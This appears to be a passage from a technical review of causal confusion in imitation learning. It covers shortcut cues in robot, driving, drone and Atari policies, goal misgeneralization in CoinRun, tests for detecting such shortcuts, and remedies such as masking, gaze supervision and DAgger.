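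Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. With proprioceptive readings among its inputs, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 centimetres. When the researchers shifted the reported hand height by the same amount as the table, the policy succeeded every time. This intervention changed only the cue, so it shows that the policy could see and move well enough at the new heights and had failed because of the height reading.

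With the readings removed altogether, the policy succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials on the lower table and 17 out of 30 on the higher one. With two wide-angle cameras on the wrist, it succeeded in 30 and 29. Across all the real-robot tasks, removing the readings raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent when the height changed, and from 6 to 64 per cent when the target or the arm moved sideways. Performance in the original positions hardly changed.

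Removal was safe under two conditions. One is that the policy outputs hand movements relative to the hand's current position. If the hand is 10 centimetres above a pen, it has to move down 10 centimetres whatever the height of the table. Policies that output absolute positions, or changes in joint angles, failed every test in new positions. The same change in a joint angle moves the hand differently depending on how the arm is bent, and a policy without joint readings may lack that information.

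The cameras also have to show everything the task requires, or removing the readings would hide information from the policy that the expert used. With only an overhead camera, the policy succeeded in 21.7 per cent of trials at new heights, compared with 98.3 per cent when it also had both wide-angle wrist cameras. The same trade-off applies to speed readings in driving policies.

The overhead camera also caused failures. On a table 100 centimetres high, the policy failed every time with it and succeeded every time without it. The wrist cameras move with the hand, so a pen looks much the same in their images at any height, whereas the overhead view changes. More varied demonstrations helped little. A policy that kept its joint readings and trained at heights from 75 to 84 centimetres succeeded in only 11.7 per cent of trials at 72 and 90 centimetres. Zhao and colleagues caution that a policy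 relying on vision alone may need further training when the background changes.

### Why reward does not remove such cues

Learning from reward by trial and error, instead of imitating an expert, corrects some of these shortcuts. A car that waited for its own brake light before braking would hit pedestrians in training and lose reward. But if a cue stays predictive in training whatever the agent does, trial and error will not reveal that relying on it is a mistake.

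Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the trained agents still avoided the obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

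The reward was correct throughout. Let R be the reward for reaching the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels the two pay out together, so the average total J is the same for any policy π:

J_R(π) = J_R′(π).

No amount of training on those levels can favour one goal over the other. The agent loses no reward by following a cue that never varies in training, and it learns whichever rule is easier for its network to learn. Another of their agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, but its training did not determine whether the goal was the colour or the shape. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

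Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. If an agent that always runs right happens to hit a random coin half the time, it would lose just 1 per cent of the available reward by ignoring the coin. But seeking the coin loses no reward on the other levels, so little offsets even this small incentive. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The amount of variation needed depends on the task, however. Agents that learned to find cheese in the corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

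The share of coins an agent collects can hide the fault by suggesting partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin could be anywhere, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Game players on easier games

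In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made Atari games easier, or at least no harder, for people, because a drop in score on a harder game could simply reflect the added difficulty. One change stops all the traffic in a game about crossing a road.

In their example from Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Earlier work had found that agents do this, even though maps of what influences their decisions highlight the ball as well. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is as visible as before, but agents that read its position from the opponent's paddle play worse.

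Each agent used a standard algorithm and trained on one game for 200 million frames. On a set of 17 games, every type of agent did worse overall on the altered versions. About 130 people also played 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version followed by the altered one. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them, although its average across the larger set stayed above that of human experts.

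The comparison favours people, because the researchers picked changes that hurt most agents and that they expected people to cope with. People could also learn during 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents could not learn any further. A drop in score shows that an agent depended on something that changed, but not necessarily on a shortcut, because an unfamiliar picture can also disrupt a network. The Pong change is stronger evidence of a shortcut, since it alters only the cue and leaves the ball unchanged.

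Some agents received a list of on-screen objects and their positions instead of the raw picture. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still affected them. A list of objects removes the background as a possible cue, but in Pong it still includes the opponent's paddle.

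## How causal confusion is detected

Detecting a shortcut requires a test in which the cue no longer predicts the right action. The Pong agents, for example, were following their opponent's paddle, but this became clear only when somebody changed the game.

### Planners that cannot see the road

The nuScenes dataset contains about 1,000 real driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Researchers use it to test *planners*, networks that predict where the car should be over the next three seconds. They usually measure the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions, and how often the predicted path would hit something. Both measures are open-loop, because the planner never moves the car.

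In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built AD-MLP, a small network that plans a car's path without cameras or any other view of the road. It receives 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, lower than that of two camera-based planners, VAD (0.37), which also receives the car's own motion, and UniAD (1.03). VAD had fewer collisions (0.14 per cent, against 0.19), but the difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an impractical toy and attribute its success to shortcomings of the test.

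The benchmark derives the command from the recorded future, so the command reveals part of the answer. For example, "left" means that the car moved more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. But the command lowered AD-MLP's error only from 0.35 to 0.29 metres, so most of the model's accuracy came from the car's own motion.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, suspected that the past positions, which a human driver produced, also revealed the path the planner was meant to predict. They removed those positions from the input and called the resulting planner Ego-MLP. They also added a third score, the share of predicted paths that cross a kerb.

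| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Kerb crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight at the current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

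Going straight at the current speed gives a lower average error than both planners that use only cameras. Li and colleagues found that 73.9 per cent of the data is straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always right. Ego-MLP is clearly worse than VAD and UniAD only on the kerb score.

On such data, learning the layout of the road can even worsen a planner's overall scores. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner with and without the extra task of mapping the lanes. Mapping cut its collision rate in turns from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent and its kerb crossings from 4.26 to 2.60 per cent. But its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, and its overall collision rate also rose, because it did worse on straight roads and only 13 per cent of the scenes are turns.

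### Are varied recordings enough?

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveE2E* that open-loop scores are useful if the scenes are difficult enough. They filmed traffic at 15 junctions in Beijing and rebuilt 800 scenes in a simulator, including U-turns, encounters with pedestrians and changing traffic lights. The open-loop score distinguished AD-MLP, the planner without cameras, from the others. Its average error was 8.36 metres, compared with 0.89 for VAD and 1.08 for UniAD. When the planners drove, AD-MLP completed 1 per cent of the scenes, VAD 35 per cent and UniAD 47 per cent.

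The principle is sound, since extrapolating the car's motion works less well when drivers often turn or stop. But AD-MLP did too badly for variety to be the whole explanation. It was already 4.98 metres off after one second. A planner that assumed constant velocity would be that far off only if the car braked or swerved at about 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of a tyre's grip. AD-MLP probably trained poorly on the 400 scenes available, so its failure is weak evidence about whether varied scenes would expose a planner that had learned to extrapolate well.

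The open-loop score also ranked the two best planners in the wrong order, since VAD had the lower error but drove worse than UniAD. In scenes that required stopping at a red light, UniAD succeeded every time and VAD in 23 per cent of cases. Yu and colleagues accept that closed-loop tests remain essential. Their own are simplified, because the other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the planner does. A survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that distance from a recorded path is limited evidence of safe driving on its own.

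A rollout shows that a policy fails but not why, because compounding error can have the same effect as a shortcut. The action predictability ratio and the error on test-time states, both described earlier, help narrow down the cause, but neither identifies the cue responsible.

### Editing what a trained model receives

A more direct test changes one input and keeps the rest the same. Li and colleagues blanked every camera image that the trained VAD planner received. It could no longer detect any object or lane, yet its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the cameras on and set the reported speed to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres. They conclude that the car's own motion dominates the planner's decisions.

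The average error understates how much VAD's cameras mattered. Blanking them raised collisions from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and kerb crossings from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent, so VAD did use its cameras in some scenes that required them.

The large effect of changing the speed reading is also weak evidence of a shortcut. A car's position in three seconds depends on its speed, and a person who believed the car was parked would also predict that it would stay put. VAD predicted almost no movement, so its error was about the distance that the real car covered. Its kerb crossings fell to 1.23 per cent because a car that stays still does not cross kerbs. The better evidence for a shortcut is the small effect of blanking the cameras.

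Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, used the same edits to measure how far a redesigned planner, AdaptiveAD, relies on data about the car's motion. One part of AdaptiveAD plans from a view of the scene built without motion data, another plans with that data, and a third combines the two plans. Setting the speed to zero raised AdaptiveAD's error from 0.47 to 4.08 metres and VAD's from 0.61 to 5.54. Both errors grew about ninefold, so by this measure AdaptiveAD is more accurate but hardly less dependent on the speed reading. But when the speed was set to an absurd 100 metres per second, AdaptiveAD's error was only 5.06 metres, compared with 14.93 for VAD.

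Tang and colleagues also gave the planners a false speed while they drove in a simulator, to measure the effect on driving as well as on the predicted path. With the speed set to zero, VAD's success rate fell from 16.9 to 3.5 per cent and AdaptiveAD's from 19.2 to 5.8 per cent. AdaptiveAD retained about three tenths of its original success rate, a modest improvement over VAD, which retained about a fifth.

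### What a model uses and what it could do without

Editing an input shows whether a trained model uses it. Finding out whether a model could do without that input requires training another model that never receives it. The two tests can give very different answers, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *WorldToken* with a diffusion policy for simulated kitchen tasks. The policy condenses the observations at each step into a single list of numbers and can receive the lists from up to ten steps. The table gives averages over two training runs.

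| Steps of history in training | Steps of history in use | Error on held-out recordings | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.149 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.148 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.138 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.132 | 48.3 |
| 10 | 1 | not given | 27.9 |

A policy trained on ten steps of history performed about 20 percentage points worse when limited to one step. A policy trained on one step from the start performed only about 1 point worse than the full ten-step policy. The ten-step policy therefore relied heavily on history that these tasks hardly required. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the tasks need memory.

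The ten-step policy was trained on histories of every length from one to ten, so a single step was a familiar input. But only about a tenth of its training predictions used a single step, so it was trained less on acting without earlier steps. The table also shows again that an open-loop score can mislead, since the error on recordings fell with every extension of the history, while success was highest at five steps, by a small margin over ten.

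The same distinction applies to the language instructions discussed in the previous section. Deleting them from the trained π0 did far more harm than training another policy without them.

Which trials fail can be more informative than the average success rate. Yang and colleagues trained another policy to sort three blocks by swapping them in a fixed sequence, where the current view does not show which swap comes next. Cutting its memory from 146 seconds to 8 lowered success from 95 to 28 per cent. The 24 trials that needed only one swap all succeeded with either memory length, and every additional failure came in a trial that needed several swaps. This is consistent with the policy using its memory to keep its place in the sequence. If the cut had simply disrupted the network in general, some of the one-swap trials would probably have failed too.

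### How edits mislead

Some edits create inputs that could never occur, such as when VAD receives a speed of zero with video from a moving car. As with the noise histories in the navigation tests, a network may fail on such inputs because they are strange, even if it does not normally rely on the edited part.

An edit can also miss a cue that reaches the model by a second route. VAD normally uses the car's motion both to build its overhead view of the scene and to plan. Li and colleagues found that its error was 0.72 metres without motion data in the planning stage, and 1.25 metres when they removed the data from the overhead view as well. Testing only the first version would have underestimated how much motion data helps. Video is another such route, because it also reveals the car's speed.

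The most convincing edits keep the input plausible and change only the suspected cue. For example, Zhao and colleagues shifted the reported height of a robot's hand by the same amount as the table. Researchers can similarly edit the prompts given to models of human behaviour.

A *saliency map* colours each part of an image according to how strongly that part influences the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) reviewed how researchers used these maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They then altered Atari games to test what the maps seemed to imply, and concluded that the maps are better at suggesting explanations than at establishing them. The later work on Pong supports this conclusion, since the maps did not show that the agents would play badly once the opponent's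 paddle stood still.

Li and colleagues similarly visualised the activity inside their simple camera-based planner. Its overhead view was most active in the area ahead of the car. In a version that also received the car's own motion, the activity shifted to the area around the car and often behind it. They suspect that this version learned almost nothing useful from the images. That is a reasonable guess, and blanking the cameras would test it.

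### Searching for the expert's causes

The tests so far can show that an imitating policy uses the brake light, but not whether the driver did, which is hard to determine from recordings alone. Standard methods of *causal discovery*, which infer a causal graph from data, check whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous situation and action are known. When de Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of extra information, and the nuisance variable carried 0.027. These values are so small that the test identifies none of the variables as a cause of the expert's action. In MountainCar, the previous situation and action completely determine the current situation, so it adds almost no information once they are known.

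De Haan and colleagues therefore designed a search that uses interventions. Suppose the observation X consists of n separate variables, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action. A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros that says which variables the policy may see. With a pedestrian, a lane marking and a brake light, the mask (1, 1, 0) hides the light. There are 2ⁿ possible masks, too many to train a policy for each, so one network learns all of them at once. For each training example, the computer draws a mask at random, and the network minimises

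E_G[ ℓ( f([X ⊙ G, G]), A ) ].

Here A is the expert's action, ℓ is the prediction error, E_G is the average over masks, and ⊙ multiplies each variable by its entry in the mask, which sets hidden variables to zero. The network f also takes G as an input, which distinguishes a hidden variable from one whose value happens to be zero. After training, fixing G gives the policy that uses only the variables G leaves visible.

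The next step is to find the best mask, and there are two ways to score the candidates.

- With *expert queries*, the computer runs a mixture of the masked policies and picks out the situations in which they disagree most. The expert says what they would do there, and each mask gets a score for how well its policy predicts the answers. In the car example, the policies disagree when there is a pedestrian ahead and the light is off. The driver's answer, "brake", counts against the masks that rely on the light.
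- With *episode returns*, the expert is not needed. Each chosen policy acts for a whole episode, and its mask's score is the total reward.

Trying every mask would still take too long. The 14 variables in the Hopper task, for example, give 16,384 masks. The search instead fits a weight to each variable, which estimates how much including that variable improves the score, and then tries promising masks more often. This assumes that the variables contribute separately, so the search could overlook two variables that are useful only together.

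On MountainCar and Hopper, the search identified the true causes whether it used episode returns or expert queries for scoring. With episode returns, it nearly matched a policy trained without the misleading cue after only tens of episodes. With expert queries, it outperformed DAgger using far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

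The Atari games required an extra step because a single pixel is not a meaningful variable. A separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Scoring by returns then raised performance on Pong and UpNDown to that of policies trained on compressed images without the misleading cue, and clearly improved performance on Enduro. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues checked the chosen mask by redrawing the image with new values for the variables the mask hid. The printed number that showed the previous action changed, while the ball and paddles stayed the same.

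Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. A policy can match most of the expert's answers and still differ on the few that decide a game.

Another difference is that expert queries suit someone who wants an accurate model of a person, while returns suit someone who wants a good policy. Suppose the expert really relies on a poor cue, like the operator who blocks more actions after lunch because of tiredness. Expert queries would tend to keep the time of day because it helps to predict the operator, but returns would tend to discard it because decisions are better without it. Scoring by returns also requires a measure of success and a safe place to try bad policies, so it can't be done on public roads.

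Both versions work best when each variable describes one thing. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar by rotating its three variables, so that each new variable combined all three originals. The rewards below are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| How the search scored masks | Separate variables | Mixed variables |
|---|---|---|
| Episode returns (30 episodes) | −137 | −145 |
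| Expert queries (20 queries) | −140 | −165 |

When every number contains some of the misleading cue and some of the true causes, no mask can remove one and keep the other.

### Choosing the starting state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither rewards nor extra questions for the expert. They choose the state in which each demonstration starts, which is often possible anyway. A randomly chosen starting state has no past in common with anything, whereas by the middle of a demonstration almost everything is correlated because of a shared past.

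In the coffee example, the cup always stood next to a bowl. If the experimenter instead places the cup and the bowl independently before each demonstration, the expert's first movements will correlate with the cup's position but not the bowl's, so the policy can safely ignore the bowl. The brake light fails the test because its state at the first moment depends only on what happened before the demonstration began, so it doesn't correlate with anything the experimenter chose, such as the random placement of a pedestrian.

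The algorithm applies this reasoning to each observed feature. It keeps a feature if at least one variable in the starting state correlates both with that feature at the first moment and with one of the expert's actions in the first H steps. Otherwise it masks the feature. The statistical test can detect nonlinear dependence as well as linear correlation. Each test takes milliseconds with 1,000 demonstrations.

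Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm will almost surely never mask a true cause. The proof requires that the starting states cover every possibility, that the causal structure stay the same over time, and that the expert react to a cause within H steps. The algorithm may still leave some nuisance features unmasked. They also prove that, when the starting state can be chosen, the algorithm catches every nuisance feature it would catch with natural starting states, and in some systems it catches more.

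The algorithm also assumes that the expert responds only to features that reflect the underlying state of the system, which limits its use for modelling people. If a driver reacted to the brake light, the algorithm could mask the light and produce a wrong model of that driver.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. In each, a coloured mark in the corner of the image revealed the expert's previous action. The masked policies performed much better than ordinary cloning. They came close to policies trained with the mark covered by hand on the pole task, but fell short of them on the arm task, probably because the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the mark from the arm. This method therefore also depends on separating the variables in an image, which is much harder with a real street than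 with a drawing of a pole.

### The tests compared

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded decisions | How well a model predicts the expert in familiar situations | Any shortcut that holds throughout the recordings |
| Rollouts | Whether the policy fails when it acts | Why it fails, and shortcuts that still work in the test setting |
| Saliency map | Which parts of an image might matter | Whether behaviour would change if they changed |
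| Training without an input | Whether a model could do without it | Whether a model that has the input relies on it |
| Editing an input | Whether a trained model uses it | Whether the expert uses it, and cues with a second route into the model; strange inputs can cause false alarms |
| Masks scored by returns | Which variables make a good policy | Poor cues that the expert really uses, and causes mixed with other variables |
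| Masks scored by expert queries | Which variables explain the expert's answers | Rare decisions that matter most, and causes mixed with other variables |
| Random starting states | Which features the policy can safely ignore, if the assumptions hold | Some misleading features, and experts who respond to irrelevant cues |

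## What reduces causal confusion

The obvious remedy for a known shortcut is to hide the cue from the policy. This works when the policy doesn't need the cue. For example, removing joint readings helped a robot arm cope with tables of different heights. Hiding the previous action is harder, because a policy can often infer it from inputs it needs, such as its own speed. Other remedies are to give more weight to the frames where the shortcut fails, train the learner with information about what the expert was attending to, or collect new data while the learner acts.

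### Hiding the previous action

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) trained a driving policy with dropout on past motion, which hides the car's earlier movements in randomly chosen training examples so that the network also has to learn to drive without them. The model could drive a real car, though it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Dropout may have contributed little to the model's success, because the paper attributes it mainly to artificial examples of difficult situations and to extra penalties for bad driving.

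Wen and colleagues tried dropout on the earlier observations of their six simulated robots. On five of them, it gave lower rewards than ordinary cloning with history. They note that the misleading information in the driving case came from a single input, while for their robots it was spread across all past observations.

Their own method keeps the history but limits what the network retains from it. An encoder E condenses the observations into a list of numbers μ. Random noise is added to μ to give e, which a second network F turns into an action. A third network, the adversary D, learns to predict the previous action from μ, while the encoder learns to prevent this.

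Removing every trace of the previous action would be self-defeating, because the current action is usually the same. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding what the current action already reveals. The objective, averaged over the training data, is

min over E and F, max over D: L(F(e), aₜ) + λ · KL(p(e) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · L(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁).

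L is the prediction error, and λ and α are weights. The first term rewards predicting the expert's action aₜ. The second penalises the encoder for passing on unnecessary information, measured by how far the distribution of e is from pure noise. The third rewards the encoder when the adversary fails to recover aₜ₋₁.

In the pedestrian example, the adversary does not penalise the camera reading, because once we know whether the driver is braking now, the reading adds no information about whether she was braking a step ago. The adversary does penalise the previous action, so if α is large enough, the learner has to rely on the camera reading. An adversary without the current action would penalise the camera reading too, because a pedestrian who is visible now was probably there a step earlier.

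The method can also remove useful information. A car's speed should affect whether the driver brakes, but it depends on what the driver just did, so the adversary penalises the encoder for retaining it.

The table shows average rewards. DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations the learner reaches, serves as a comparison.

| Robot | One observation | History | History with dropout | Adversarial method | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
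|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 688 (100,000 queries) | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

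Without needing new data, the adversarial method beat cloning with history on every robot, though only barely on the humanoid. On Hopper, Wen and colleagues also checked that the method worked for the intended reason. When they used the adversary without the noise penalty, a new network given the encoder's output and the current action predicted the previous action no better than one given only the current action. The policy's error on held-out recordings rose about tenfold, yet its reward more than doubled. When the robots worked from images, however, the method did not significantly improve performance.

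### A shortcut that moved

*Aero-VPA* shows how a policy can replace one shortcut with another. Its policy flies a simulated drone between waypoints in a forest of randomly placed trees. It receives a camera image with depth, the direction of the next waypoint, and measurements of the drone's motion, including the last velocity command.

To find out what the cloned policy relied on, the study replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. The expert's commands at two such moments typically differ by 1.13 metres per second. Swapping the last command changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, towards the expert's command at the other moment. Swapping the image or the waypoint changed it by only 0.01 metres per second, so the drone was in effect flying without regard to the trees or its destination.

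A second policy trained without the last command copied the drone's measured velocity instead. Swapping the velocity changed its output by 1.17 metres per second. It predicted the recordings almost as well as the first policy but crashed in 70 per cent of its missions, mostly into the ground.

A later policy, trained with both inputs hidden, did respond to the image and the waypoint. But its typical error on recordings was 0.31 metres per second, compared with 0.02 for the original policy, presumably because it is hard to steer a drone without knowing how fast it is moving. The last command also still affected its output through a component that forecasts what the camera will see next.

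### Giving more weight to changes

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes copying to unbalanced data, since frames in which the expert's action changes are rare. It proposes giving these frames more weight in training, which requires neither labels nor an expert.

In the pedestrian example, giving ten times the weight to frames where the driver's action changes raises the odds of braking after a sighting from 0.19 to 1.9. The most accurate predictor then follows the camera, and any weight above about five has this effect. The weighting would also emphasise meaningless jitter in an expert's movements, and it can't add situations that the expert never encountered.

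*Aero-VPA* tried a version of this. If d is the difference in metres per second between the last command and the expert's next one, each frame has the weight

min(1 + d/0.1, 10).

The study tested this version, and others that hid inputs, on policies already trained with DAgger. The table gives success rates in per cent over 180 missions. The last column gives the rates with a safety filter added, which is described below.

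| Training | Input the policy mainly copied on expert recordings | Success | Success with safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of DAgger | Last command | 21.1 | 52.2 |
| Two rounds | Last command | 12.8 | 42.8 |
| Three rounds, last command hidden | Measured velocity | 11.1 | 43.9 |
| Three rounds, last command and velocity hidden | Neither | 13.3 | 45.0 |
| Three rounds, both hidden in half of the training frames | Last command | 15.6 | 45.6 |
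| Three rounds, more weight on changes | Last command | 15.6 | 50.0 |

None of the remedies improved on a single round of DAgger. This comparison is weak because the study trained each policy only once, did not train an ordinary third-round policy, and gave less weight to the DAgger data in the version with more weight on changes. But the swap tests show directly that neither dropout nor reweighting stopped the copying.

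### Using what the expert looked at

The remaining remedies based on recordings try to identify the causes of the expert's actions instead of removing one suspected cue. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use eye movements. They recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. For each frame, they combined the gaze points from just before and after into a mask g, with values near 1 where the person looked most and near 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

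L = L_BC + λ · ‖φ(o) − g‖²,

where L_BC is the usual cloning error, φ(o) is a map of how active the image network is at each place in the image o, and λ is a weight. The second term, averaged over the pixels, pushes the network to respond most strongly to the places where the person looked. The trained policy does not need an eye tracker.

On the ordinary games, this raised scores by an average of 13.0 per cent over plain cloning. On versions with the previous action printed on the screen, the gain was 27.1 per cent. (The paper's headline figure of 179 per cent compares the method's gain with the gains of other methods.) In the driving simulator, the score improved by about 8 per cent on both familiar and unfamiliar routes.

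Training with gaze reduced the harm from the printed action but did not remove it. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy with the printed action still scored lower than plain cloning without it. Covering up a known cue of this kind would usually work better than training with gaze.

An earlier paper, *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019), uses gaze to set how likely the network is to drop out each part of the image. In a driving simulator, the car travelled about 55 per cent farther before its first mistake than with uniform dropout. Combining this method with the gaze loss gave the largest average gains on the Atari games, 22.7 per cent on the ordinary versions and 32.7 per cent on those with the printed action.

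Gaze can identify only cues at a particular location in the image. The printed action is in a corner where players have no reason to look, but a policy can also infer its previous action from how the whole scene has moved. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed to prevent that kind of copying. The method also works best if misleading cues do not attract the expert's gaze, and the researchers discarded recordings in which players were distracted. A real driver, however, glances at the dashboard and may react to something at the edge of vision without looking at it.

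### Asking the demonstrator

*CIVIL* has the demonstrator stick small printed markers on the relevant objects and describe the task aloud, for example "pick up the cup", while guiding the robot. An image model finds the marked and named objects, and the computer blacks out the rest of the picture. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its network also learns to predict the markers' positions. Another network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the trained robot doesn't need markers or speech.

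In one study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, and another five minutes to teach it using markers and speech. They gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and speech and 9 with them. The researchers then trained each method on about seven minutes of the pooled data. The robot succeeded in more than 77 per cent of trials when trained with markers and speech, compared with about 40 per cent for ordinary cloning.

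Some of this gain probably came from precision rather than from avoiding shortcuts. The cup always started in the same place, yet the robot trained by behavioural cloning failed to pick it up in 48 per cent of trials, against 15 per cent with the new method. Marker positions would help with grasping even if nothing in the scene were misleading. In addition, eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before.

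A person can forget to mark an essential object, or mark an irrelevant one. Forgetting is the more serious mistake, because the computer then blacks out something that ordinary cloning could have used. The method also assumes that demonstrators know what they are reacting to, but a person may slow down because of a cue they haven't consciously noticed and so can't name.

### Searching for a mask inside a transformer

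*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Causal-ACT, a method that requires no extra information from the demonstrator. It applies de Haan and colleagues' mask search, scored by episode returns, to a transformer that predicts action chunks. The masks cover 153,600 numbers that an image network produces.

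A simulated robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes were always in the same places on the table during training, but were absent at test time. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Other cubes present | Other cubes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 89 | 23 |
| Causal-ACT | 96 | 82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | not given | 48 |
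| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | not given | 2 |
| Standard, trained with six cubes of varied colour and position | not given | 34 |
| Standard, trained with one to six varied cubes | not given | 91 |

Training with random masks accounts for part of the improvement, since even a random mask doubled the standard policy's success. Random masks over so many numbers hide almost exactly half of them every time, so the policy had never trained on a complete set. The 2 per cent result therefore does not show that extra information is harmful.

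It is also doubtful that the standard policy failed because of a shortcut. The empty table may have looked unfamiliar to it. Cubes that never move cannot predict where the red cube will be, although the policy might use them as landmarks. When the six cubes varied in colour and position, they could not serve as fixed landmarks, but success was still only 34 per cent. It rose to 91 per cent when training also included emptier tables.

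Chen and colleagues prove that the rule linking the true causes to the expert's action is well defined even if the image features influence one another. But a mask cannot separate relevant from irrelevant information when a single number encodes both. The rewards will also hardly favour a mask that ignores the extra cubes unless the cubes are absent from some rollouts.

### Collecting data where the learner goes

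DAgger can break a misleading correlation without anyone having to identify it. The copycat car in the pedestrian example never brakes, so half the frames in its first rollouts show a pedestrian ahead of a car that was not braking, and the driver labels each of these frames "brake". If these rollouts and the original recordings supply equal numbers of frames, the odds of braking after a sighting rise from 0.19 to about 9.6, so the retrained car brakes when the camera reports a pedestrian.

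But the car then never sets off again, because the only examples of a car already braking come from the driver's own recordings, where the driver nearly always kept braking. In the second round, the car spends much of its time braking on a clear road, and the driver labels those frames "go". After that round, the car responds to what the camera shows.

This works because the learner's own actions determine the cue. DAgger would not help a robot that finds the cup by looking for the bowl, because the bowl would still be next to the cup in every rollout.

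DAgger's main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. In Wen and colleagues' tests, it beat the adversarial method on all five robots for which it used 1,000 queries. On the humanoid, it needed 500,000 queries for a modest gain. At five seconds per answer, that would take a person about 700 hours. The expert also has to say what they would do in situations created by the learned policy's mistakes.

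Some variants of DAgger let the expert take control instead of labelling individual frames. According to *Aero-VPA*, HG-DAgger lets a human expert decide when to take over, while SafeDAgger uses a learned safety policy. Taking over may be more natural than labelling, but somebody has to be ready to do it.

The expert in the drone study was an automatic planner with a complete map. It took over when the drone flew too close to a tree, too low or too far off course, or when the drone stopped making progress. The planner also labelled every state the drone reached, which a person could hardly do at 30 frames a second. The policy flew about half of the first round and about 64 per cent of the third.

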